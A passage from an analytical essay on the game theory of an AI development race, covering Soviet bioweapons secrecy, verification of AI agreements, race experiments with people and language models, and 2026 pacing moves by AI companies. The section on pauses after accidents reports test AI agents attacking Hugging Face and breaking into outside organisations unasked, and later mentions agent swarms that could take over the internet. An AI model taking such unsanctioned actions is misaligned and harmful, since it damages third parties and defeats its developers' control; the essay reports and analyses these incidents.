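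The Convention had no inspectors. A country that suspected another could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The Soviet Union had long refused to let foreign inspectors in. The United States had less reason to insist on inspections than it would have had with nuclear weapons, because it had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, partly on the grounds that they had little military use. Inspections would also have been hard to design, since much of the equipment used to make vaccines can also make weapons.

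### What Moscow believed and what it risked

The Soviet documents are still secret, so Zilinskas infers the leaders' motives mostly from what scientists said later. Many people in the programme seem to have believed that the Americans were cheating too. President Nixon had publicly renounced biological weapons, and reporters had watched the American stocks being destroyed. But when four Soviet officials visited a former weapons site in August 1972, their leader, the health minister, complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told scientists in the secret laboratories that the United States was still developing germ weapons. The usual story was that the work had moved to universities and private companies, so touring an empty army laboratory could not disprove it.

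Zilinskas thinks the heads of Soviet intelligence knew better but may not have told anyone else. Military intelligence often exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for new weapons.

People who believed the briefings saw secret racing as self-defence, like a player in a stag hunt who is sure that its rival is racing. Anyone who knew the truth and still wanted the programme was like a player in a prisoner's dilemma, who prefers to race even if its rival does not. More openness from Washington could have influenced only the first group, and only if they had heard about it.

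Some of the pressure for the Soviet program had little to do with the United States. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist who advised the Politburo, wanted Soviet biology to catch up with the West. He reportedly said that the Party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." A payoff matrix with two countries as its players leaves out scientists' interest in getting support for their own research.

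Leonid Brezhnev reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union needed Western credits, agriculture and technology for a while, but would continue its huge military programmes and be ready for a more aggressive foreign policy by the mid-1980s. If the quotation is accurate, he wanted both the weapons and the benefits of the rival's cooperation, which a successful secret racer gets. Discovery of the biological weapons programme would have put the credits and technology at risk. This may be why that programme was even more secret than the nuclear one, which broke no treaty.

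The Soviet Union suffered rather little when its program was discovered. In the models, a cheater loses by being caught because its rival starts racing too. But the United States did not want to make biological weapons again, so it could not credibly threaten to. It also had not suffered the terrible losses of a side that holds back alone, because its nuclear weapons still deterred the Soviet Union. In an AI race, the cheated side would have much more reason to retaliate and much more to lose by acting late.

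If the West had had a 4% chance of exposing the programme each year, the programme would have had an even chance of staying secret for 17 years. At 20% a year, about the rate that deterred a cheat in the repeated game when AGI was distant, that chance would have been about 2%. One famous case can't establish the true rate, and nobody can count the programmes that were never found. But a country racing secretly to superintelligence might need to stay hidden for only a year or two.

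### The inspector as a spy

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating explains very little of why countries so rarely limit their weapons, because a country can prove that it is complying by letting inspectors in. If inspectors catch every breach immediately, a country gains nothing by signing a treaty and then cheating, because its rival sees it arming and responds just as it would have without a treaty.

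Inspections thorough enough to catch a cheat may also give a rival information it could use to plan a strike or win an arms race. An agreement must therefore let inspectors see enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather break the agreement and exploit what it has learned.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can try to arm in secret while another watches it. Suppose each attempt costs the first state 1 and has a 10% chance of producing a new weapon worth 50 to it. The second state offers a reward of 10 for compliance and withdraws it if it catches the attempt or if the weapon appears. The expected gain from arming is 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4. If inspectors have a probability τ of catching an attempt that has not yet produced a weapon, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9τ) × 10. The loss is greater than the gain if τ is above one third.

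If the weapon is worth 100 instead of 50, τ has to be above 89%. Suppose the state could safely accept inspections that catch at most 60% of attempts, but more intrusive ones would expose it to attack. An agreement would then be possible for the weapon worth 50 but not for the one worth 100. A decisive technology therefore needs the most revealing inspections.

A country that cannot accept intrusive inspections may be invaded over weapons it does not have, as Iraq was by the United States in 2003. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because Saddam Hussein believed the United States would use them to help overthrow him. American analysts knew how well Iraq had hidden its weapons in the past, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them.

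Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on inspections. The great powers managed to limit only large warships, which spies could count. Most Cold War agreements also covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Others, such as the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, allowed inspections because they seemed safe enough.

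These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them partly for their variety, so the cases cannot show how often the same problem has prevented other agreements. Their model also assumes that inspectors never accuse an innocent state, which Iraq gives good reason to doubt. Iraq also shows the risk of relying on inspectors alone, since they learned of most of its biological programme only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel.

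Inspectors checking an AI data centre for a forbidden model might also learn how the country trains its other models, what its army uses them for, or where a saboteur could do the most damage. The proposal to deter racing by threatening sabotage therefore makes inspections harder for countries to accept. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be safer where civilian firms own the sites than where the military does. If they are right, governments that want an AI treaty should negotiate it before they take over the labs.

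### What inspectors could see

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines how countries could check compliance with several possible AI agreements, under deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's post on the report describes an ideal system as one that shows whether a country is obeying the rules while keeping its most important secrets safe. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) argues that new tools could make such a system possible. The tools would have to work very well to remove Coe and Vaynman's problem, because a country must trust what they report and trust that they report nothing else.

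The confidence inspectors can have depends mostly on whether they already know where the chips are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements and divides the inspectors' work into watching known data centres, tracking new chips, and finding hidden ones.

Researchers who propose ways to verify AI agreements are most confident about monitoring known data centres. Inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun parts of a declared training run to see whether the results match. If they were still unsure what the chips were doing, they could have the power cut off. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds a practice borrowed from nuclear inspectors, who compare a building with its plans to check for hidden rooms.

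New chips are also fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the most advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed.

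Finding chips that already exist is much harder. Of about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them, but it has located the data centres of only 15%. It searched public sources for large sites, so governments could find more. Still, between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner.

Satellites can reliably spot a data centre that uses more than 10 megawatts, mainly by its cooling equipment, but may miss a smaller one. Ten megawatts can run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of 100,000 would draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), and that demand would also be visible to anyone monitoring the power grid. But a country could generate a lot of power in secret, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers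 produce more than 130 megawatts. Chips are also becoming about 1.6 times as efficient each year, so after three years a 10-megawatt site could do about four times as much computing.

People may reveal a project that satellites miss. Researchers, builders and suppliers all know something about it, and inspectors can interview them or protect those who come forward. Seven of the eight proposals provide for on-site inspectors, but only two provide for tracking where AI researchers work. The Soviet case suggests that this is a gap, though a hard one to fill. Tens of thousands of people worked in the programme, yet 17 years passed before Pasechnik exposed it. A free press might have shortened that time considerably.

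### How likely is a cheat to be caught?

According to *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency aims for about a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of a significant amount of nuclear material. If AI inspectors could do as well, and in time for the other side to respond, they would deter every potential cheater in the one-off game with secret racing. That includes a side that puts the chance of catastrophe at only 5%, which would take an 84% chance of detection to deter.

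But diversion means taking material from a stock that inspectors already know about. The paper uses the same 90% for secret enrichment plants, which seems optimistic because inspectors must first find the plants.

AI has no agreed target of this kind. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research, including several for finding secret projects, and ranks them by an informal comparison of costs and benefits. The ranking may help a government decide what to fund first, but the government can't tell from it whether the chance of catching a cheat is 40% or 80%.

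Aarne and Petrie do calculate the chance of catching a country that tries to slip doctored chips into the supply. If inspectors thoroughly test one chip in every 1,000, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 doctored chips. For 10,000 doctored chips, enough for a fairly large cluster, the chance is over 99.99%. For a single chip, which might be enough to steal a finished model, it is 0.1%. These figures assume that the test always recognises a doctored chip and that the doctored chips pass through an inspected factory.

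Combining several methods of finding a hidden site helps less than it might seem to. Satellites, power monitoring and informants are not really independent, because a smaller site is harder to find by all of them. Four methods that each had a 30% chance of finding a site would together have a 76% chance if they were independent, but a lower chance if they tended to miss the same sites. The more a country can do with a small site, the less useful these methods may be.

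False alarms also become a problem when inspectors must check many buildings. The world had about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts in 2023. If each had a 1% chance of wrongly appearing suspicious, inspectors would expect five false alarms, and a treaty under which every alarm counted as proof of a violation would almost certainly collapse. Six of the eight proposals allow challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspicious site before anyone retaliates. This works only if the accused country lets them in, and Iraq often refused.

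### Chips that enforce the rules

Aarne and Petrie's hardware-enabled guarantees, the small processors that report on what an AI chip is doing, could support two kinds of agreement. In a verification-only agreement, the processors show whether a country is following the rules but don't stop it from breaking them. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips won't run forbidden work.

To compare the two, Aarne and Petrie give mutual restraint a value of 1 and both defeat and catastrophe a value of 0. Let U be the value of winning, p the chance of catastrophe in a race, and w the chance that a country wins after secretly breaking the agreement. Cheating is worth U × (1 − p) × w, so the agreement is stable as long as w is below 1/(U × (1 − p)):

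| Value of winning | Highest safe w if p = 10% | Highest safe w if p = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 74% | 95% |
| 2 | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | 37% | 48% |

If the limit is below 50%, cheating pays even when the rival discovers it immediately and the two then race on equal terms.

Aarne and Petrie take the top left figure as their main example and think that good verification could keep a cheat's chances below 74%. This limit assumes that U is no more than 1.5, meaning that mutual restraint is at least two thirds as good as victory. If restraint is only half as good, the limit falls to 56%. They also admit that most states would rather lose to other people than be destroyed by an AI. A state that would not lose everything if defeated has more reason to risk cheating.

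Suppose that a cheat is sure to win if undetected and has an even chance if caught. Keeping its overall chance of winning, w, below 74% then requires a detection probability of at least 52%, and keeping it below 56% requires at least 89%.

Chips that enforce the rules would stop most countries from cheating, but a country that found a way around the rules could have a longer lead, because its rivals' chips would still be restricted. If this gave the cheater a 75% chance of winning even after its rivals discovered the breach, w would be at least 75%, so certain detection would not keep it under the 74% limit. Tampering with chips one by one would be slow, and inspectors might notice, but a software flaw could remove the restrictions from a very large number at once.

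A cheating country might be able to switch off its rivals' chips. In one version of the scheme, the rules expire unless the leading countries sign an update, and chips lock when their rules expire. A country that had secretly freed its own chips could refuse to sign, which would lock everyone else's. Letting any one country extend the old rules would prevent this, but a country could then agree to stricter rules in public while secretly extending the old ones for some of its own data centres.

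Verification-only agreements leave a country that cheats with a shorter lead, but they could collapse much faster. Every country would still have huge numbers of unrestricted chips, so as soon as one broke the rules, all of them could start dangerous training runs. A country that expected such an intense race would have a higher p, and therefore less reason to start one.

### A sprint at the end

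A country might also learn from inspections that it is about to lose. Tan expects good monitoring to reduce the pressure early in a race, because a leader that knows its rival is years from deploying an AGI can spend more time on safety. But near the end, a country that sees its rival about to succeed may deploy its own unsafe AI first.

In the earlier example with an AI worth 5, a country loses 3.5 if it deploys first and 5 if its rival does, while both get 0 if neither deploys. A country that can't see what its rival is doing should therefore deploy if it thinks there is more than a 70% chance that the rival is about to. If it puts that chance at 30%, it waits when there are no inspectors, but with inspectors it deploys in the 30% of cases in which they report that the rival is ready. If it puts the chance at 80%, it always deploys when there are no inspectors, and inspectors can prevent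 this in the 20% of cases in which the rival isn't about to deploy.

Monitoring is therefore more likely to start a sprint between countries that weren't very worried about each other, and more likely to prevent one between countries that already feared the worst. Inspectors would be much less likely to start a sprint if they reported only whether a country had stopped.

Tan's remedy, sharing the prize, would remove the reason to sprint. In this example, a guaranteed share of 30% would be enough, because leading and following would then both be worth −4.25.

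### Is breaking out too easy?

Aschenbrenner argued against an AI treaty on the grounds that a few months of secret work could be decisive. Coe and Vaynman's argument is a partial answer, since it implies that under perfect inspections a cheat does no better than it would with no treaty. But in the treaty they describe, only one side holds back, and the other gives up no weapons by signing. In an AI pause both sides stop, and the leader may lose part of its lead by waiting or find that restarting a large research programme takes longer than expected.

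Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, doubts that a short lead is worth much, because the performance gap between American and Chinese AI systems shrank from 9% to 2% in 13 months. If leads vanish that quickly, a country gains less by breaking a treaty. However, a secret project's lead could last longer, because it publishes nothing, while the laggard in an open race can study the leader's products and copy its methods. And if superintelligence makes it possible to disable a rival's weapons, a lead may need to last only a few weeks to be valuable.

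The length of the pause matters too. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed Plan A, under which the United States and China would pause AI development from 2035 to 2040, count each other's chips and allow training only in audited data centres. In Gan's main scenario, such a pact lasts only about 19 months. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up 4.4 months after the start instead of 12.

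Five years therefore looks like a long time to keep such an agreement going. But the time to catch up shrinks in that scenario because both countries keep adding chips. A secret project could not do that if inspectors tracked every new chip. It would have only the chips it had hidden before the treaty, which would be a shrinking share of the world's computing power. Finding hidden chips would then matter most in the first year or two.

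A country could still expel the inspectors and use all its declared chips to race openly. The breach would be obvious, but the other side would have very little time to respond. Chips that block forbidden work would help most in this case, because the country would have to break into its own hardware before it could start.

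## How players have behaved: experiments and AI companies in 2026

Players in a theoretical model know the payoffs and calculate correctly, but real players may not. Evidence of how they behave now comes from experiments in which people and language models play a simplified AI race, and from the leading AI companies, which in 2026 made promises, paused training and answered each other in public.

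### A race in which each player risks only itself

Both experiments are based on a game that Han, Pereira and colleagues designed in *To regulate or not* (2019). Developers advance towards a large prize over many rounds and earn a small benefit in each. Every round, a developer plays either safe (restraint) or unsafe (racing). Safe play has a small cost and moves the developer one step. Unsafe play avoids that cost and moves it further, for instance 1.5 steps, but may lead to a setback that wipes out all its earnings. The probability of a setback is r if the developer always plays unsafe, and half of r if it plays unsafe half the time.

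Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so a prize that arrives 1.5 times as fast counts for 1.5 times as much. Suppose that the prize is worth 10 and dwarfs everything else. Their assumptions then give one player these payoffs:

| Setback risk r | Both safe | Only this player unsafe | Both unsafe | Only this player safe | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 12 | 6 | 0 | Deadlock |
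| 50% | 5 | 7.5 | 3.75 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70% | 5 | 4.5 | 2.25 | 0 | Stag hunt |
| 90% | 5 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0 | Stag hunt |

Han and colleagues divide the range of r a little differently. Below 33%, unsafe play is better for everybody, and they think regulation could do harm. Between 33% and 78%, all players would be better off playing safe, but unsafe play takes over in simulations of 100 players who tend to copy whoever is doing best. Above 78%, safe play spreads without regulation.

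At the top of their middle range, the game is a stag hunt. When r is 70%, safe play is best against a safe rival. But against a rival who is equally likely to play safe or unsafe, unsafe play gives 3.4 on average and safe play gives 2.5, so unsafe play still spreads. This game has no suicide race, because a player who stays out of a race gets nothing.

All this applies when the prize is close. If it is very far off, the small benefits of each round matter more, and safe players do better, as do conditional players, who start safe and then copy their rival's last move.

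### What people did

Fernández Domingos and Han turned the game into an online experiment. They recruited 471 people, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs as rival companies. Each race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after every round, averaging nine rounds. Players could see each other's earlier moves, earnings and position.

A safe move advanced a player one step and an unsafe move one and a half. Unsafe moves also earned more in every round, whatever the rival did. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. The winner faced the risk of a setback only after the race ended, and would then lose everything earned in it. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

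Under these rules, two players who always play safe can expect 59 points each. If both always play unsafe, each can expect 61 if the maximum risk is 10%, but only 27 if it is 60% and 7 if it is 90%. People played unsafe more than half the time in all three groups. From the second round on, the average shares of unsafe moves were 64.0%, 55.8% and 56.4%, respectively.

Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted less unsafe play at 90% than at 60%, but found no difference. The 10% group did play unsafe more often than the others, though this comparison is not very reliable because they added that group later, and 69% of its members were from South Africa, compared with 23% of the 60% group. Once they controlled for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between the groups were no longer statistically significant.

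Players often played unsafe even at a risk of 90% because the rules make it tempting. The risk grows with the number of unsafe moves, but one is enough to break a tie. In a nine-round race, a player who plays unsafe once against a rival who never does wins the whole prize with a 10% risk of a setback. That is worth 99 points, compared with 59 for staying safe. The teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model cut their precautions for the same reason, since a small cut can change who wins.

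The rival's last move best predicted what a player would do next. The odds of an unsafe move were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. A separate test of the players' attitudes to risk predicted almost nothing.

The paper's title attributes unsafe play to falling behind, but the evidence for this is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were further ahead played unsafe less often, but this result is statistically significant only when the analysis also accounts for a player's first move. In a simpler version of the analysis, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they warn against treating either as cause and effect.

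### What language models did

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) compared these people with seven language models that played the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's GPT-5 nano, 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4 nano, and between 73% and 83% for three of Google's Gemini models.

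Pham and colleagues also give the rate at each level of risk for five of the models, based on 20 players per cell. The figures for people exclude the first round.

| Share of unsafe moves | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
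| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but the two OpenAI models hardly responded to it. Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at the lowest risk and almost never did at the highest.

People differed from each other much more than copies of one model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into 11 common patterns of play and found all 11 among the people, while every race by Claude Opus 5 fell into two of them. GPT-5.4 nano came within two percentage points of the human average but did not play like a person. A rival's last move mattered most in predicting what people would do but helped little in predicting the model's moves.

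The models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this properly only on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17% of the time. In the models they tested for the effect of wording, changing the description of the company's executive from the most cautious to the most risk-tolerant raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points. A government that asked a language model whether to race might get an answer that depended more on the wording of the question than on the danger.

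### What a private risk leaves out

In both experiments, a player cannot suffer a setback if it always plays safe or if it loses the race, however reckless its rival is. An AI catastrophe, by contrast, would kill the loser along with the winner. At a maximum risk of 90%, two players who always play unsafe in a nine-round race expect 7 points each. If one of them plays safe in the first round, it falls behind and loses the prize but keeps about 17 points.

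A player can escape a private danger entirely by playing safe, but not a shared one that its rival is also creating. A private risk should therefore deter people more than a shared one, so it is discouraging that raising the private risk from 60% to 90% made no difference. But nobody in the experiment could hurt anyone else. If a setback had also wiped out the rival's earnings, some people might have been more careful, while others might have given up on safety because they could no longer protect themselves.

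Han and colleagues report that their results barely change when the racers share the setbacks. This is probably because a player who loses the race in their game has almost nothing left to lose in a shared setback. A country that lost an AI race would still have its population to lose.

AI companies face both kinds of risk. If a company's AI breaks into somebody else's computers, the company may lose customers or face lawsuits while its rivals carry on. If an AI escapes everyone's control, the rivals suffer too.

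### Promises with conditions

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped the promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

The old promise suited a suicide race, while the new February policy suits a leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, whose precautions depend on its lead. Because the policy depends on a company's lead and not on its rivals' behaviour, two equally advanced labs that both adopted it would never pause, even in a stag hunt where each would gladly stop if the other did. Rivals can read the policy, but they cannot easily tell when it would apply, because Anthropic judges its own lead and some of its models are unreleased.

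In June, Anthropic suggested something closer to a pact. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* describes a global mechanism to slow or pause development, in which all the leading labs would have to take part and credibly show that they were complying. A player in a stag hunt would propose this, but the proposal also committed Anthropic to little. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* points out that the labs had no way to confirm that a rival had stopped, no agreed threshold for going too fast, and no body with the authority to call a pause.

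OpenAI said that week that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments should set the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed in July. Signing a letter doesn't bind anyone, but it can change what companies expect of each other, which matters in a stag hunt.

### Pauses after accidents

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked. OpenAI then paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic's models had also broken into outside organisations during tests. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. The Associated Press reported that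 OpenAI paused the training of its latest models again in September, after further incidents.

Neither company waited for the other to stop. For this work, each seems to have been in a harmony game, because a company gains little by training agents that attack strangers, whatever its rivals do. That doesn't make the whole contest a suicide race, since the risk was largely private and the August pauses lasted only weeks. Rivals also learned of the pauses only because the companies announced them.

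### The September essay and the replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) took the attack as a warning that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He also thought that AI development had sped up drastically since the summer because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because safety researchers could learn little from the models of that time, but he argued that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

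Amodei's plan has three steps, and Anthropic committed only to the first, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety promises and report incidents. Limits on speed would come only in the other two steps, an agreement among companies in democratic countries and then one with authoritarian governments.

A company that lets evaluators in could be playing either a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. In a stag hunt, a player might well let others see what it is doing before asking them to slow down. A player in a prisoner's dilemma could also let evaluators in, because doing so doesn't require it to slow down.

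Sam Altman replied the same day. He agreed about pacing and promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, writing "we will do the same" (post reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Like the people in the experiment, Altman copied his rival's last move, though here the move was openness rather than restraint. Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, but added that research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Rivals would then see fewer new products and might wrongly conclude that development had slowed.

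Evaluators' findings are more useful than a company's own reports because the company does not write them. Amodei says Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages but concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, calls this the most important line in Amodei's essay. What a rival learns still depends on how much the evaluators are allowed to publish.

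Amodei wanted a different approach to China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he insisted on keeping China behind through restrictions on chips and better protection against model theft. A longer lead would make it easier for the American companies to slow down, but to China it would look like a pause in which the leader keeps the prize. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to preserve American hegemony. President Trump also rejected a slowdown.

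On 29 September, however, Trump and the heads of six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures provide oversight of a company but don't limit how fast it develops AI. The accord is voluntary and unenforceable in court. In game theory terms, its main value would be to make inspection normal, so that a company that refused would stand out.

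### The six-week delay

By late autumn METR, the evaluation group Amodei had named as an example, had reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Fudenberg and Koh's ideal inspector would do nearly the opposite, revealing whether a lab has stopped but not how far it has got. The estimate is useful to the public and to governments, but a rival that reads it may decide it has to speed up.

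On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had postponed the start of pretraining, the long first stage in building a model, from November to January. This was the first move that directly slowed a major training run without an accident to prompt it. Amodei said the company wanted better security and alignment first, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. He also announced a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model for research on more capable ones, and proposed a law that would make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days.

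The delay did not depend on what any rival did. Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the gap between American labs seldom exceeds a few months, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Six weeks is about half of a three-month lead, but only between a tenth and a quarter of the lead over China. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) notes that Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, so it lost less than six weeks of progress. The company also moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and related work, with over 100 more to follow. This may be better evidence of its priorities than the delay, because it uses up the resource that Grace's Alice had to divide between capabilities and safety.

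A player convinced that it was in an arms race would not have given up even six weeks. But Amodei does not think he is in a suicide race either. He calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable," partly because authoritarian states might build AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. The delay instead fits a leader that uses part of its lead to work on safety, as in Roussel and colleagues' model, or a company that hopes for cooperation in a stag hunt and makes a small first move. If a rival had caught up by January, a leader using its lead this way would start training, while a company that cared only about its own safety standard would keep waiting.

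Amodei's call for a law is easier to interpret. A company that wants binding limits on everyone, including itself, prefers mutual restraint to a mutual race, so it is not in deadlock. It could be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, and the law would help in both.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, answered within hours. They proposed limiting how far an AI may exceed human intelligence and raising the limit as safety methods improved. UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, a Chinese version of the same article, reports that a company would have to show it could handle the risks of one level before moving to the next, starting with whether people can monitor and understand what the model is doing. OpenAI said it would rather give up superintelligence than lose human control. Its offer was conditional, since it wanted common rules so that a careful company would not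 lose to a reckless one. OpenAI did not say what role governments should play or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

OpenAI also promised to regularly publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If every lab did this, each could follow the others' progress. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admitted that labs calculate perplexity in different ways, so the figures are hard to compare.

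### What rivals cannot see

Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check that it delayed anything. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* complains that outsiders never saw the original date, won't see the day training starts, and must let Anthropic decide when its safety work is good enough. The 14-day rule has the same weakness, because it exempts safety work and the company decides which research qualifies.

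Anthropic provided the one piece of harder evidence in October, when it told investors in the prospectus for its stock-market listing that it had recently delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. This statement is more credible than an essay because a false claim in a prospectus could bring legal penalties. Tech Trenches, though scornful, accepts that the schedule really changed and does not accuse Anthropic of secretly training the postponed model. Suspicion alone would not be evidence that any company is racing in secret.

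Honest companies are also hard for rivals to judge. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. A rival that judged Anthropic by what it sold to the public would have underestimated it for those four months. Later, the rival would have overestimated Anthropic, because it would have seen new versions of two models on 9 November and no sign that the training of their successor was late.

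In Fudenberg and Koh's example with a hazard of 6% a year, two firms could still pace despite four months of hidden progress, provided each expected the other to do so. Google, however, did not appear to slow down. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, though these releases are weak evidence of what Google was training at the time.

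### Other reasons to slow down

A company may slow down for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. Better security around a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, protects a very expensive asset from thieves. Delaying releases until the company can detect misuse protects it from scandal. The slowdown is still real, but a company with these motives may restrain itself even if it thinks p is tiny.

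Critics have long suspected that Anthropic wants rules that would protect it from competitors. In *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), Axios expected the company's June proposals to renew that charge, along with the claim that it uses frightening scenarios as marketing. According to UA.News, the economist Alex Tabarrok has replied that companies usually capture their regulators slowly and behind closed doors, whereas the whole country is arguing about AI. That is a fair reason to doubt that Anthropic would succeed in capturing its regulators, but it doesn't show that the company doesn't want to.

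The timing of Anthropic's share sale has added to the suspicion about marketing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reported in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while calling for a slower race. The company went public on 19 November and announced the delay 11 days later, and its shares rose 15.9% that day. If investors reward restraint, then restraint is a less costly signal than it seems. But a major stock index added Anthropic the same day, which forced some funds to buy, so nobody can tell how much of the rise was due to the announcement.

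AI labs may also have a financial reason to slow down. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each new generation of models costs far more than the last, so labs that spent less on racing could more easily make a profit. In game-theory models of the race, this raises the payoff from mutual restraint and makes a pact easier to keep. But a pact that makes labs more profitable also looks like a cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells AI chips, opposes slowing down.

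Amodei says Anthropic stays near the front to encourage what he calls a race to the top, in which a careful company shows that good practices are possible and others copy them. He says this works best for the leading company, and admits that being ahead also speeds up everyone else. This resembles the saviour premium in Tan's model, except that the careful company tries to make its rivals safer as well as to beat them. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that rivals copy the racing along with the good practices. If even Anthropic's precautions are far from adequate, as Zvi believes, that is a bad trade, and a company in second place could set much the same example while speeding up the race less.
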